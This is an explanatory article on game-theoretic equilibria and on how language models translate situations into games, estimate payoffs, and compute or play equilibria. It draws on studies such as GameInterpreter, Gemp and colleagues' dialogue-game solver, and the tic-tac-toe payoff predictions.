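# Language model agents as players and equilibrium finders in multi-agent games

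## Games, equilibria and how solvers find them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Economists apply it to auctions and price wars, political scientists to arms races, and computer scientists to poker. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now used both to play games and to analyze them. LLM agents bid, bargain and compete with each other. LLMs can also describe a situation as a game and work out what rational players would do in it. In both cases, the standard is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Algorithms for finding equilibria date back to the 1950s, and many have proven guarantees about their results.

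### Tables and trees

A game in normal form consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for every player under every combination of actions. All players choose at once. A two-player game can be written as a table, like the one below for asymmetric matching pennies. Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Left | Right |
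| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right) and Column wants to avoid a match. Row gets 4 from one match but only 2 from the other.

A player who always takes the same action plays a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as Top 30% of the time and Bottom 70%, and is evaluated by its expected payoff. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, and its payoff profile lists what each player earns.

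Most games outside textbooks unfold over time and hide some information from at least one player. Game theorists represent these games as trees, called the extensive form. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) describes the standard construction. Each node represents the history of play up to that point. Players move at decision nodes, Nature moves at chance nodes (by dealing cards, for example), and the leaves give the payoffs. Hidden information is represented by information sets, which are groups of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart.

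In Kuhn poker, a toy game that researchers use for tests, the deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King, and each of two players sees one card. A player with the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent holds the Jack or the King, so those two nodes form one information set, and the player must act the same way at both. A pure strategy in a tree is a complete plan, with an action for every information set. The player who moves first in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions at each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 plans. Every finite tree has an equivalent table of such plans, but the table is exponentially larger, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Some solvers therefore work directly on the tree.

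### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an epsilon-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can choose their actions at random, with whatever probabilities they like.

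Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell one of the two players would rather switch. To find the mixed equilibrium, we can use a result that von Stengel (2021) proves in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, that a mixed strategy is a best response only if every action it uses is also a best response. A mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of its actions' payoffs, so mixing never earns a player more than the best single action. So if Row mixes at equilibrium, Column's probabilities must make Top and Bottom earn Row the same payoff.

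Let Row play Top with probability $p$ and Column play Left with probability $q$. Row's two actions earn

$$\text{Top: } 4q + (1-q) = 1 + 3q, \qquad \text{Bottom: } q + 2(1-q) = 2 - q,$$

which are equal when $q = 1/4$. Column's two actions earn

$$\text{Left: } p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p, \qquad \text{Right: } 2p + (1-p) = 1 + p,$$

which are equal when $p = 1/2$. At equilibrium, then, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left a quarter of the time. Row earns 1.75 and Column 1.5. There is no other equilibrium, because if either player settled on a single action the other would have a single best reply, and the pure case has already failed.

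Row's probabilities depend only on Column's payoffs, so the 4 doesn't make Row more likely to play Top, which surprises most people. If the 4 became a 9, Row would still play Top half the time, but Column would play Left a ninth of the time instead of a quarter.

Exploitability measures how far a profile σ is from equilibrium. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

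$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \Big]$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's strategies. The sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

If Row instead plays Top 95% of the time while Column still plays Left a quarter of the time, Row loses nothing, because both of its actions still earn 1.75. For Column, Left now earns 1.05 and Right earns 1.95, so its current mixture earns 0.25 × 1.05 + 0.75 × 1.95 = 1.725. Column could gain 0.225 by always playing Right, and Row has nothing to gain by switching, so exploitability is 0.225. If Column does switch, it earns 1.95 instead of the equilibrium's 1.5, and Row drops from 1.75 to 1.05. Row's score shows no loss until then, so average earnings against a fixed opponent are a poor test of whether an agent plays an equilibrium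 strategy.

Papers define this measure differently. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2022) uses the formula above and calls it NashConv. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) takes the largest single gain instead of the sum and calls it regret. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang et al., 2022) omits the subtraction, which gives the same value only when the players' current payoffs sum to zero. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang et al., 2023) states that, for two players, an ε-equilibrium has exploitability of at most 2ε, and a profile with exploitability ε is an ε-equilibrium. It also fixes payoffs between 0 and 1, because values of ε are hard to compare across games without a common payoff range.

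In a Nash equilibrium, players randomize independently. A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert. One gets 3 and the other 2 if both hear Bach, the numbers swap for Stravinsky, and both get nothing if they choose different concerts. If the mediator picks the concert by tossing a coin, each expects 2.5. In the equilibrium where they mix independently, each expects only 1.2, because they often choose different concerts. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, with a mediator whose messages carry no information about the other players' actions.

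### What classical solvers guarantee

The easy case is the two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that an equilibrium arises when each player maximizes their payoff in the worst case, and this turns the search into a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. With $R_{ij}$ as Row's payoff for row $i$ and column $j$, and $x_i$ as the probability of row $i$:

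$$\text{maximize } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i R_{ij} \ge t \text{ for every column } j, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

The solution is exact, and the running time grows polynomially with the size of the table. A player who uses it earns at least $t$ on average whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is specific to zero-sum games. The pennies game above is not zero-sum, since its payoffs add up to 5 in one cell and 3 in the others. Row's equilibrium mixture earns 1.75 on average at equilibrium, but only 1.5 against a Column player who always picks Right.

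The Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 finds an equilibrium in general two-player games. It gives every action of both players a label. A strategy pair has an action's label if the action is never used or is a best response to the other player's strategy. A pair with all the labels is an equilibrium, because every action in use is then a best response. The algorithm starts from an artificial point that has all the labels but isn't a strategy pair, drops one chosen label, and follows the only path that keeps the rest.

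In the pennies game, the path that starts by dropping Top's label has four moves. Row moves to pure Top, and Column moves to its best reply, pure Right. Row prefers Bottom against Right, so Row shifts weight from Top to Bottom until Bottom has weight one half, where Left becomes as good as Right for Column. Column then shifts weight from Right to Left until Left has weight one quarter, where Top is again as good as Bottom for Row. This restores Top's label, so the strategy pair has all four labels and is the equilibrium derived above.

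Von Stengel explains why the algorithm always reaches an equilibrium in a nondegenerate game, one in which no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than actions it plays with positive probability. Each point on the path has only one way onward, so the path cannot loop or return to its start and must end at an equilibrium. However, Li and colleagues cite games on which the number of steps is exponential. The algorithm may also miss other equilibria because they lie on paths it never enters.

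Another family of solvers learns from repeated play. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. If Row has played Top in 95 of 100 rounds, Column plays Right next. The frequencies approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games, which include games where all players get the same payoff. In other games, they may cycle forever.

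Regret makes such guarantees precise. A player's regret after many rounds is the difference between what the best single fixed action would have earned and what the player earned. Zhou and colleagues restate the theorem that links regret to equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, if the players' regrets per round are at most ε₁ and ε₂, their average strategies form an (ε₁ + ε₂)-equilibrium. The strategies they use in the last round may still be far from equilibrium.

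Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm widely used in computer poker, applies this to game trees. At every information set, it keeps a running total, for each action, of how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy, weighted by the probability that Nature and the other players lead the game there. On the next pass, it gives more probability to actions with larger positive totals. Reducing regret at each information set separately reduces regret in the whole game, so in two-player zero-sum games the average strategy approaches equilibrium without the need to write out the table of plans. The proof does not hold for other games. Konicki and colleagues, who built a variant of CFR for a stricter kind of equilibrium, prove it correct for two-player zero-sum games and rely on experiments for other games.

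Double oracle suits games with too many strategies to list. It solves a small game restricted to a few strategies for each player, finds each player's best response in the full game to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, adds those responses to the small game, and solves again. When neither best response is new, the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. In the worst case, the algorithm adds every strategy. This happens in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with only Rock. The best response to Rock is Paper, the equilibrium of the game restricted to Rock and Paper is for both players to choose Paper, and the best response to Paper is Scissors.

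### Why general games are hard

Nash's proof shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give an efficient way to find one. Computer scientists have since characterized the difficulty using a class of problems called PPAD. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) defines this class through a directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of paths and cycles. A short program can compute any node's neighbours, but the graph itself may be exponentially large. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, and the obvious method is to follow the path from its start, as the Lemke–Howson algorithm does.

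Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. Most specialists believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. Polynomial-time algorithms can find approximate equilibria, but with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best guarantee that Li and colleagues report is an ε just above 1/3. At such an equilibrium, a player could still gain about a third of the payoff range by switching strategies.

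These results describe the worst case. In two-player games with random payoffs, some algorithms almost always find an equilibrium in polynomial time. When such a game is very large, playing every action equally often is already close to equilibrium, so a low exploitability score is weak evidence of skill.

In a two-player game, each player's expected payoff is linear in the other's probabilities, but adding a third player introduces products of probabilities, so the equations for an equilibrium become polynomial. Finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for another class, FIXP, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts.

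Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, because a linear program over the payoff table finds one for any number of players. But Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues showed in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) that computing an approximate correlated equilibrium can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium when players choose from continuous or combinatorial sets too large to list.

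The size of the table is itself a problem. With $n$ players and $|S|$ strategies each, it has $|S|^n$ cells, so three players with three strategies need 27 cells and ten players with three strategies need 59,049. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of players choosing each strategy matters, and the ten-player table has only 66 distinct cases. Ten interchangeable players with ten strategies each still have 92,378.

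### Empirical games and the PSRO loop

So far we have assumed that the payoffs are known. Nobody has the payoffs for a real auction or negotiation, but it may be possible to simulate one. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the analyst picks a handful of strategies, simulates them against each other many times, enters the average payoffs in a table called the empirical game, and runs a solver on it.

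Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the next good is worth to them: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Because the bidders are interchangeable, there are only ten distinct combinations of strategies, and the researchers simulated each one 10,000 times. When all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5. A bidder who switches to 0.5 while the others stay at 0.3 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9, so all three bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium of the empirical game.

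An equilibrium among the three simulated strategies may not be an equilibrium of the auction itself. The simulator may be wrong about the auction, the averages carry sampling error, and nobody tried a bid of 0.2. The last problem is the hardest to fix, because running more simulations of the same three strategies cannot reveal a profitable fourth.

This gap is enormous for LLM agents, whose strategies map prompts and conversation histories to text. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluating even one strategy profile takes a lot of computation when payoffs depend on long exchanges.

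Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced by Lanctot and colleagues, searches systematically for the missing strategies. It is double oracle with simulated payoffs and learned best responses. The strategies are whole policies, which are rules for acting in every situation of the game, and the empirical game between them is called the meta-game. PSRO repeats the following steps.

1. Start with one policy for each player, usually random play.
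2. Simulate every combination of policies and fill in the payoff table.
3. Solve the meta-game. The component that does this, the meta-solver, returns a mixture over each player's policies.
4. For each player, search for a new policy that does as well as possible against the others' mixtures. The component that does this is the oracle. In the original work it is a neural network that learns by trial and error against opponents drawn from the mixture.
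5. Add the new policies, simulate the missing table entries, and return to step 3, until the oracle finds nothing better.

The choice of meta-solver determines which algorithm the loop implements. If the meta-solver puts all weight on the opponent's latest policy, the loop is iterated best response. If it weights all past policies equally, the loop is fictitious play, and if it uses a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, the loop is double oracle.

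In a finite two-player zero-sum game with exact best responses and exact payoffs, PSRO with a Nash meta-solver eventually reaches an equilibrium, though it may have to add every pure strategy first. McAleer and colleagues point out that exploitability can rise before then, so a run that stops early may end with a more exploitable mixture than it had before. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the Nash-based guarantees do not hold beyond two-player zero-sum games. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) solves the meta-game for correlated equilibria instead.

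In practice, the main weakness is the oracle. If its responses always earn within ε of the best response's payoff, then a loop that stops because the oracle finds no improvement has reached an ε-equilibrium, up to the error in the payoffs. If the oracle's accuracy is unknown, stopping shows only that this particular oracle found no improvement.

### The jobs a language model can take over

An LLM can do almost any part of this work. It can turn a description in ordinary language into a game with players, actions and payoffs. Where there is no simulator, it can estimate the payoffs or act as the simulator. It can compute the equilibrium, either in its own reasoning or by calling a solver. It can also propose strategies, as the oracle does in PSRO. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies the PSRO loop to LLM-based search for heuristics and uses a linear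 program to compute the mixture. Finally, an LLM can write the code for new solver algorithms, or play the game itself.

The classical guarantees cover only part of this chain. A linear program computes an exact equilibrium for the table it is given, so a wrong payoff in the table can produce a wrong equilibrium. An agent that has the right equilibrium must still play it, which in the pennies game means choosing Top half the time rather than 95% of the time.

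## Turning a described situation into a game and estimating its payoffs

Solvers take payoff tables or game trees as input, but most situations are described in prose. Someone must first decide who the players are, what each can do, what each knows when choosing, and what every outcome is worth to each of them. LLMs translate small games well, though they often make mistakes about what each player knows. Payoffs are harder to estimate because many have no correct value to check against.

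### From a description to a game file

*From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) introduces GameInterpreter, which turns a natural-language description into a game tree for Gambit, a software package that computes equilibria. The LLM writes Python code that calls pygambit, Gambit's programming interface, and running the code produces the game file. In the first stage, the LLM sees three worked examples and writes only the commands that group nodes into information sets. In the second, it receives those commands and writes the code for the whole tree. If the code crashes, the LLM receives the error message and may try again up to three times.

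Information sets are handled in a separate stage because mistakes in them are easy to make and hard to notice. In the tree for the matching pennies game from the previous section, Row moves first, and a single command specifies that Column can't distinguish the two nodes that follow. If the LLM omits that command, the code still runs and Gambit accepts the file, so error correction has no error message to work from. But Column now sees Row's choice and answers Top with Right and Bottom with Left, so the solver reports that Row earns 1 instead of 1.75 and Column earns 2 instead of 1.5.

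The researchers tested three OpenAI models on 18 games, with five attempts at each, and checked the game trees by hand. GPT-4o produced at least one correct tree for all 18 games, GPT-4 for 15 and GPT-3.5 for one. This measure is generous because a user without an answer key doesn't know which of the five trees to trust. GPT-4o got all five right in 11 games. It was right in all 35 attempts on the seven games with perfect information, and in 40 of 55 attempts on the eleven where some player lacks information, including two of five on Kuhn poker. Without the first stage, it still produced a correct tree at least once for all seven perfect-information games, but for only two of the other eleven.

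One of the games shows how the errors arise. A leader picks S or C, and a follower sees the choice but has a small chance of misreading it. In a sample that Deng and colleagues print, GPT-4o's comments describe a chance node with the outcomes "correctly interpreted" and "misinterpreted". Its code then groups the first outcome after S with the first outcome after C. With those labels, the code wrongly implies that the follower can't tell a correctly read S from a correctly read C. The same code is right if the second stage labels the outcomes "sees S" and "sees C" instead.

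Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o translate descriptions of games into Prolog, a logic programming language. Autoformalization means translating ordinary language into a formal one. The prompt contained general rules for playing any game and a worked Prisoner's Dilemma, and a Prolog solver sent any syntax errors back to the model to correct. The 110 descriptions covered five classic two-player games. Most were new stories from business, politics or family life, and half gave no numbers for the payoffs.

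The code had valid syntax on the first attempt in 108 cases. The researchers dropped five descriptions as incomplete or ambiguous and judged 88% of the other 105 translations correct in meaning. The translations were correct for all ten textbook descriptions, 90% of the new stories with numbers and 83% of those without. Most errors were wrong payoffs in the table. Some of them were in Prisoner's Dilemmas, even though the prompt contained a solved one. Without a worked example, GPT-4o failed even on the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, where its code allowed a player to move twice and treated every position as final.

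GameInterpreter later translated this whole collection and two extra games correctly, though GPT-4o needed a second attempt for 10 of the 112 descriptions. Producing payoff tables with two actions per player was therefore already close to a solved problem for a 2024 model.

When a description gave no numbers, Deng and colleagues accepted any payoffs that fit the order implied by the text. That order is enough to find equilibria in pure strategies, but mixed equilibria depend on the numbers themselves, which these scores don't check. In Bach or Stravinsky, if the preferred concert is worth 3 and the other 2, each player in the mixed equilibrium picks their own favourite 60% of the time. If the LLM writes 2 and 1 instead, the figure is 67%. Both sets of payoffs fit the description, so the mixing probabilities come from the LLM's choice of numbers.

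### Larger games as programs

Writing out every node quickly becomes impractical for larger games. The largest game in GameInterpreter's test was Kuhn poker, with 25 decision nodes. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) instead had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the game as a program, in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. The LLM received the rules and five recorded games, and wrote functions that list the legal moves, update the position, and compute what each player observes and earns. Automatic tests compared the program with the recordings and sent failures back to the LLM.

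The approach learned all five perfect-information games. On four of the five games with hidden information, the programs predicted at least 98% of new transitions correctly. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, accuracy was 75% to 79% after 500 calls to the LLM (the paper's table and text give different figures). An agent that used these programs to search ahead matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of the ten games. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, plays out many simulated continuations and doesn't compute an equilibrium.

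The repair loop probably matters a lot. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on seven games without letting it correct its code. The code passed 98% of checks on its form and 85% of checks under random play, but only 34% of checks on the rules and 14% of checks on whether the program could reconstruct a history consistent with what a player had seen. GPT-4o is also older and weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of the rule checks may be wrong because an LLM wrote them.

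*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that accuracy on randomly played games, the usual test, doesn't guarantee that a program is good enough to play with. A player who searches for winning moves can reach positions that random play almost never does, and an error in a rare rule may matter only in those positions.

### Dialogue as a game

Unlike a board game, a negotiation has no list of legal moves, since a player can say anything. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by defining each action as an instruction to an LLM. The experiments used PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model that is far behind current ones, so the numerical results are more dated than the method.

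In the game tree, a player at a decision node picks an instruction from a short list, such as "use an assertive tone". The next node is a chance node, where the LLM writes a message under that instruction. The message counts as a random draw because the LLM could have written a different one. Messages are public, while the instructions and each player's valuations stay private. After a fixed number of messages, or once an LLM classifies the conversation as over, another LLM acts as judge and assigns each player a payoff. A solver then computes a mixed strategy for the tree, and during play the LLM receives instructions drawn from that strategy.

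The three kinds of dialogue were debates, meeting scheduling and fruit trading. In the debates, the instruction was to argue from logic, authority or emotion, and the judge scored each side 0 or 1. In meeting scheduling, the instruction gave a day of the week to propose, and players earned their private value for the agreed day. In fruit trading, the instruction specified a tone, and players earned the change in value of their basket. In one example, Bob values a banana at 5 and a kiwi at 3, so trading one banana for two kiwis would earn him 1.

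To measure the judge's errors, Gemp and colleagues wrote short template dialogues with known payoffs, 1,000 for each type of outcome. The table below gives the average errors as a share of the payoff range. The last column shows how often the judge got the sign of the payoff wrong.

| Domain | Judge | Agreed | Rejected | Unfinished | All | Wrong sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduling | PaLM2-S (small) | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 42% |
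| Scheduling | PaLM2-L (large) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 12% |
| Fruit trading | PaLM2-S (small) | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 46% |
| Fruit trading | PaLM2-L (large) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2% |

The larger model is much better overall, and the researchers used it from then on. But its average errors are low in large part because of dialogues without a deal, where the payoff is zero. On agreed deals, its error was 11% of the range in scheduling and 14% in fruit trading. The templates also state the deal plainly, which real haggling often doesn't. In one generated dialogue, John and Elroy were still exchanging offers. The judge correctly found no agreement but still scored a made-up trade of Elroy's six kiwis for four blueberries, using John's valuation of blueberries, and gave Elroy −2. With Elroy's own valuation, that trade would have been worth +6 to him, and the correct payoff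 was 0. Debates have no known payoffs, so nobody could measure the judge's error there.

The LLM also has to follow the instructions. To test this, a classifier model read each message and guessed which instruction had produced it. In debates, it guessed correctly in 75 of 100 cases for the smaller PaLM 2 model. The rate was 98% for arguments from logic, 61% for emotion and 56% for authority. The larger model did worse, as the next table shows. The classifier was also a PaLM 2 model, so some of the failures may be its own mistakes.

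| Domain | Instruction recognized, PaLM2-L | By chance | NashConv | CFR gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 47% | 33% | 0.024 | 0.106 |
| Scheduling | 26% | 14% | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Fruit trading | 43% | 33% | 0.009 | 0.038 |

The last two columns are averages over 200 generated games in each domain, solved with CFR. NashConv is the exploitability, or remaining incentive to deviate, when both players follow the solver. CFR gain is what a player gains by switching to the solver's strategy when both start from a baseline LLM with no particular instruction. The gains are about four times the NashConv, so the solver's advice helped. Trading and scheduling aren't zero-sum, so CFR isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in them, and the low NashConv there is an empirical finding.

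Both columns use the judge's payoffs, so they show only that the solver worked on the tree it was given, not how close the players are to an equilibrium of the actual negotiation. NashConv can also be low if the LLM half doesn't follow its instructions, because the branches of the tree then lead to similar conversations with similar payoffs, so players gain little by deviating.

A fixed list of instructions may also leave out the best one, so Gemp and colleagues ran PSRO with an LLM as the oracle. The LLM proposed new tones at random, and the researchers scored each against the current equilibrium and added the best one to the list. In the fruit-trading game, the list began with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and the equilibrium put most weight on "submissive". PSRO added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic", and by the end "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic" had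 most of the weight. When the researchers instead used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks a fair and efficient agreement, it selected "calm". Each player may gain individually by haggling angrily, even though both would do better if they stayed calm.

They also trained a small neural network to imitate the solver, so they didn't have to build a game tree for each new negotiation. In a game where each player chooses an agent to negotiate for them, players at equilibrium chose the imitator over the baseline 76% of the time in fruit trading, but only 44% in scheduling.

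Later work has kept parts of this design. *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) describes a system in which LLM agents with assigned roles build a tree path by path and a separate LLM sets the payoffs at the leaves. An ordinary program then solves the tree from the leaves back to the root. Gemp and other researchers also had Gemini write games as code, so the simulation doesn't need the LLM once the program exists. Translation errors can still occur when an agent consults a solver during play. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes ToolPoker, an LLM agent that plays nearly as well as CFR. It trails CFR by 3 chips per 100 games, partly because it sometimes gives the solver the wrong cards.

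### Predicting the payoffs of unfamiliar games

The PaLM 2 judge scored finished conversations. Predicting a game's payoff before anyone plays it is harder, because the payoff depends on how the players will play. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, nearly all of them new. They changed the board size, the number of pieces in a row needed to win, or the rules, so that in some games three in a row loses. For 78 of the games, they could estimate the first player's payoff under optimal play, which was always 1 (a win), 0 (a draw) or −1 (a loss).

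In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then asked LLMs to predict these payoffs from the written rules, 20 times per game. The table shows how well the average predictions tracked the optimal payoffs (R², where 1 is a perfect fit) and how far off they were.

| Predictor | R² | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.89 | 0.06 |
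| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| o3 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| People new to the games | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Simulated random play | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 | 0.42 |

GPT-4 estimated payoffs no more accurately than a simulation of players who move at random. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much more accurate, and by 2025 the best of them outperformed people who had never played the games. GPT-5's average error was 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 7.5% of the range. Tree search, which plays the games out, was still more accurate, so it makes sense to run a program for the game if one exists. The models may not be simulating much. In DeepSeek R1's reasoning, which can be read in full, simulated play was less common than analogies to known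 games and attempts at calculation.

These are small board games with clear rules and no hidden information. It is unknown how well the result carries over to the value of a lawsuit or a trade deal, where there would usually be no optimal payoff to compare with.

### How payoff errors affect the equilibrium

Suppose the estimated table has the right players and actions, and that no payoff in it is off by more than δ. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s true payoff and $\hat u_i$ for the estimate. A mixed profile's payoff is a weighted average of table entries, so it is off by at most δ as well. Let σ be a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game. If player $i$ switches to any other strategy $\sigma_i'$ in the table, then

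$$u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) \;\le\; \hat u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) + \delta \;\le\; \hat u_i(\sigma) + \delta \;\le\; u_i(\sigma) + 2\delta.$$

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle one holds because σ is an equilibrium of the estimated game. So no player can gain more than 2δ by deviating in the true game, which makes σ a 2δ-equilibrium. If the solver is accurate to ε, the bound becomes 2δ + ε. The argument also works for game trees, where expected payoffs are averages over leaves.

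The bound depends on the largest error in the payoff table. Gemp and colleagues report average errors, and some individual payoffs must be further off than the average. The bound also assumes that the game's structure is right. In the pennies game with the missing information set, every payoff at the leaves is exact, but the answer is still wrong.

If the payoffs come from simulation, we can calculate how many plays a given accuracy requires. Take two players with five strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1. The table has 25 cells and 50 payoffs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of $m$ independent plays is off by δ or more to $2e^{-2m\delta^2}$. For all 50 averages to be within δ with 95% confidence, it is enough that

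$$50 \cdot 2e^{-2m\delta^2} \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 2000}{2\delta^2}.$$

With δ = 0.05, that is about 1,520 plays per cell, or 38,000 for the table, and it guarantees only a 0.1-equilibrium. Halving δ takes four times as many plays. A larger table needs only slightly more plays per cell (about 1,800 with ten strategies each), but it has 100 cells, so the total rises to about 180,000. An auction simulator can run that many plays quickly, but they take a lot of time and compute when each play is a long conversation between LLMs. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of payoffs, so fewer plays are needed if the payoffs vary little. With a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly 45 plays per cell would be enough.

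A small error can still change which action the solver picks. Suppose action A earns Row 0.500 and action B earns 0.508, whatever Column does. Row should play B. If the table overstates A by 0.01, A appears to earn 0.510 and the equilibrium has Row playing A. Row loses 0.008. A single error of 0.01 can reverse the order only if the true gap is smaller than 0.01, so the mistake can't cost Row more than that. (If B were also understated by 0.01, the gap could be up to 0.02, which is the 2δ bound.)

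A small error in Row's payoff can greatly change Column's payoff, even when Row loses little. For example, Column might earn 1 when Row plays B and 0 when Row plays A. If an error of 0.01 in Row's payoff switches Row's choice from B to A, Column's payoff falls from 1 to 0. So an estimated table can be good enough for advising Row and still lead to a badly wrong prediction of what will happen.

Playing the game more times reduces random error, such as the variation from one conversation to the next, but not any bias in the judge's scores. If the judge is biased by up to 0.07 and sampling error is at most 0.05, the result is a 0.24-equilibrium, and unlimited sampling would only bring that down to 0.14.

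If a judge adds 0.07 to everything Row earns, Row's comparison between actions stays the same and so does the equilibrium. A bias that depends on the player's own action can change both. Gemp and colleagues' design is exposed to this kind of bias because the actions are tones and styles of argument and the judge reads the resulting text. A judge that overrates confident writing would make "assertive" look like a better strategy than it is. PSRO could make this worse, since it keeps whichever new tone scores highest and may find the ones that the judge overrates most.

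The LLM could extract the terms of the deal and leave the calculation to code when the payoff requires only arithmetic, as in fruit trading. This would have corrected the wrong valuation in Elroy's case, but not the invented trade.

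## Computing an equilibrium from a payoff table, with and without a solver

Given a payoff table, an LLM can work out the equilibrium in its own text or pass the table to a solver. How well LLMs work out equilibria without a solver is hard to test, because a correct answer may come from memory. Many textbooks print the Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies with their solutions, so a model can get these games right without doing any arithmetic.

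### Early tests on famous games

Models from 2023 and 2024 often did badly even on famous games. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several studies in which GPT-4 and similar models struggled to choose the best action in games with two actions per player.

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, tried to help models find equilibria by using a workflow, a fixed sequence of prompts without code or a solver. The model finds the opponent's best response to each of its own actions and its own best response to each of the opponent's, then looks for two actions that are best responses to each other. For games played in turns, the prompts guide the model through backward induction, which solves the last decision first and works back to the start.

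Hua and colleagues ran ten classic games ten times each. With the workflow, the share of runs in which the players reached an equilibrium rose from 32% to 69% for GPT-4o, from 45% to 76% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 59% to 71% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 78% to 81% for o1, an early reasoning model. In the largest table, a game between two firms with six output levels each, Sonnet's successes rose from three in ten runs to ten, but o1's fell from seven to three. The researchers couldn't explain the fall because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning. It may be noise, since with ten runs on each side a gap that large turns up by chance about one time in six.

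Some models made mistakes even when given the steps. In one game, Alice can stop, which gives both players 0, or escalate. If she escalates, Bob can back down, which gives her 1 and him −2, or escalate too. If he escalates, Alice chooses again, and her better option gives both players −1. Bob prefers −1 to −2, so he would escalate, and Alice should stop at the start to get 0 rather than −1. Claude 3 Opus treated Bob's choice as a matter of chance without working out what he would do, and recommended escalating on the grounds that a chance of 1 or −1 is better than a certain 0.

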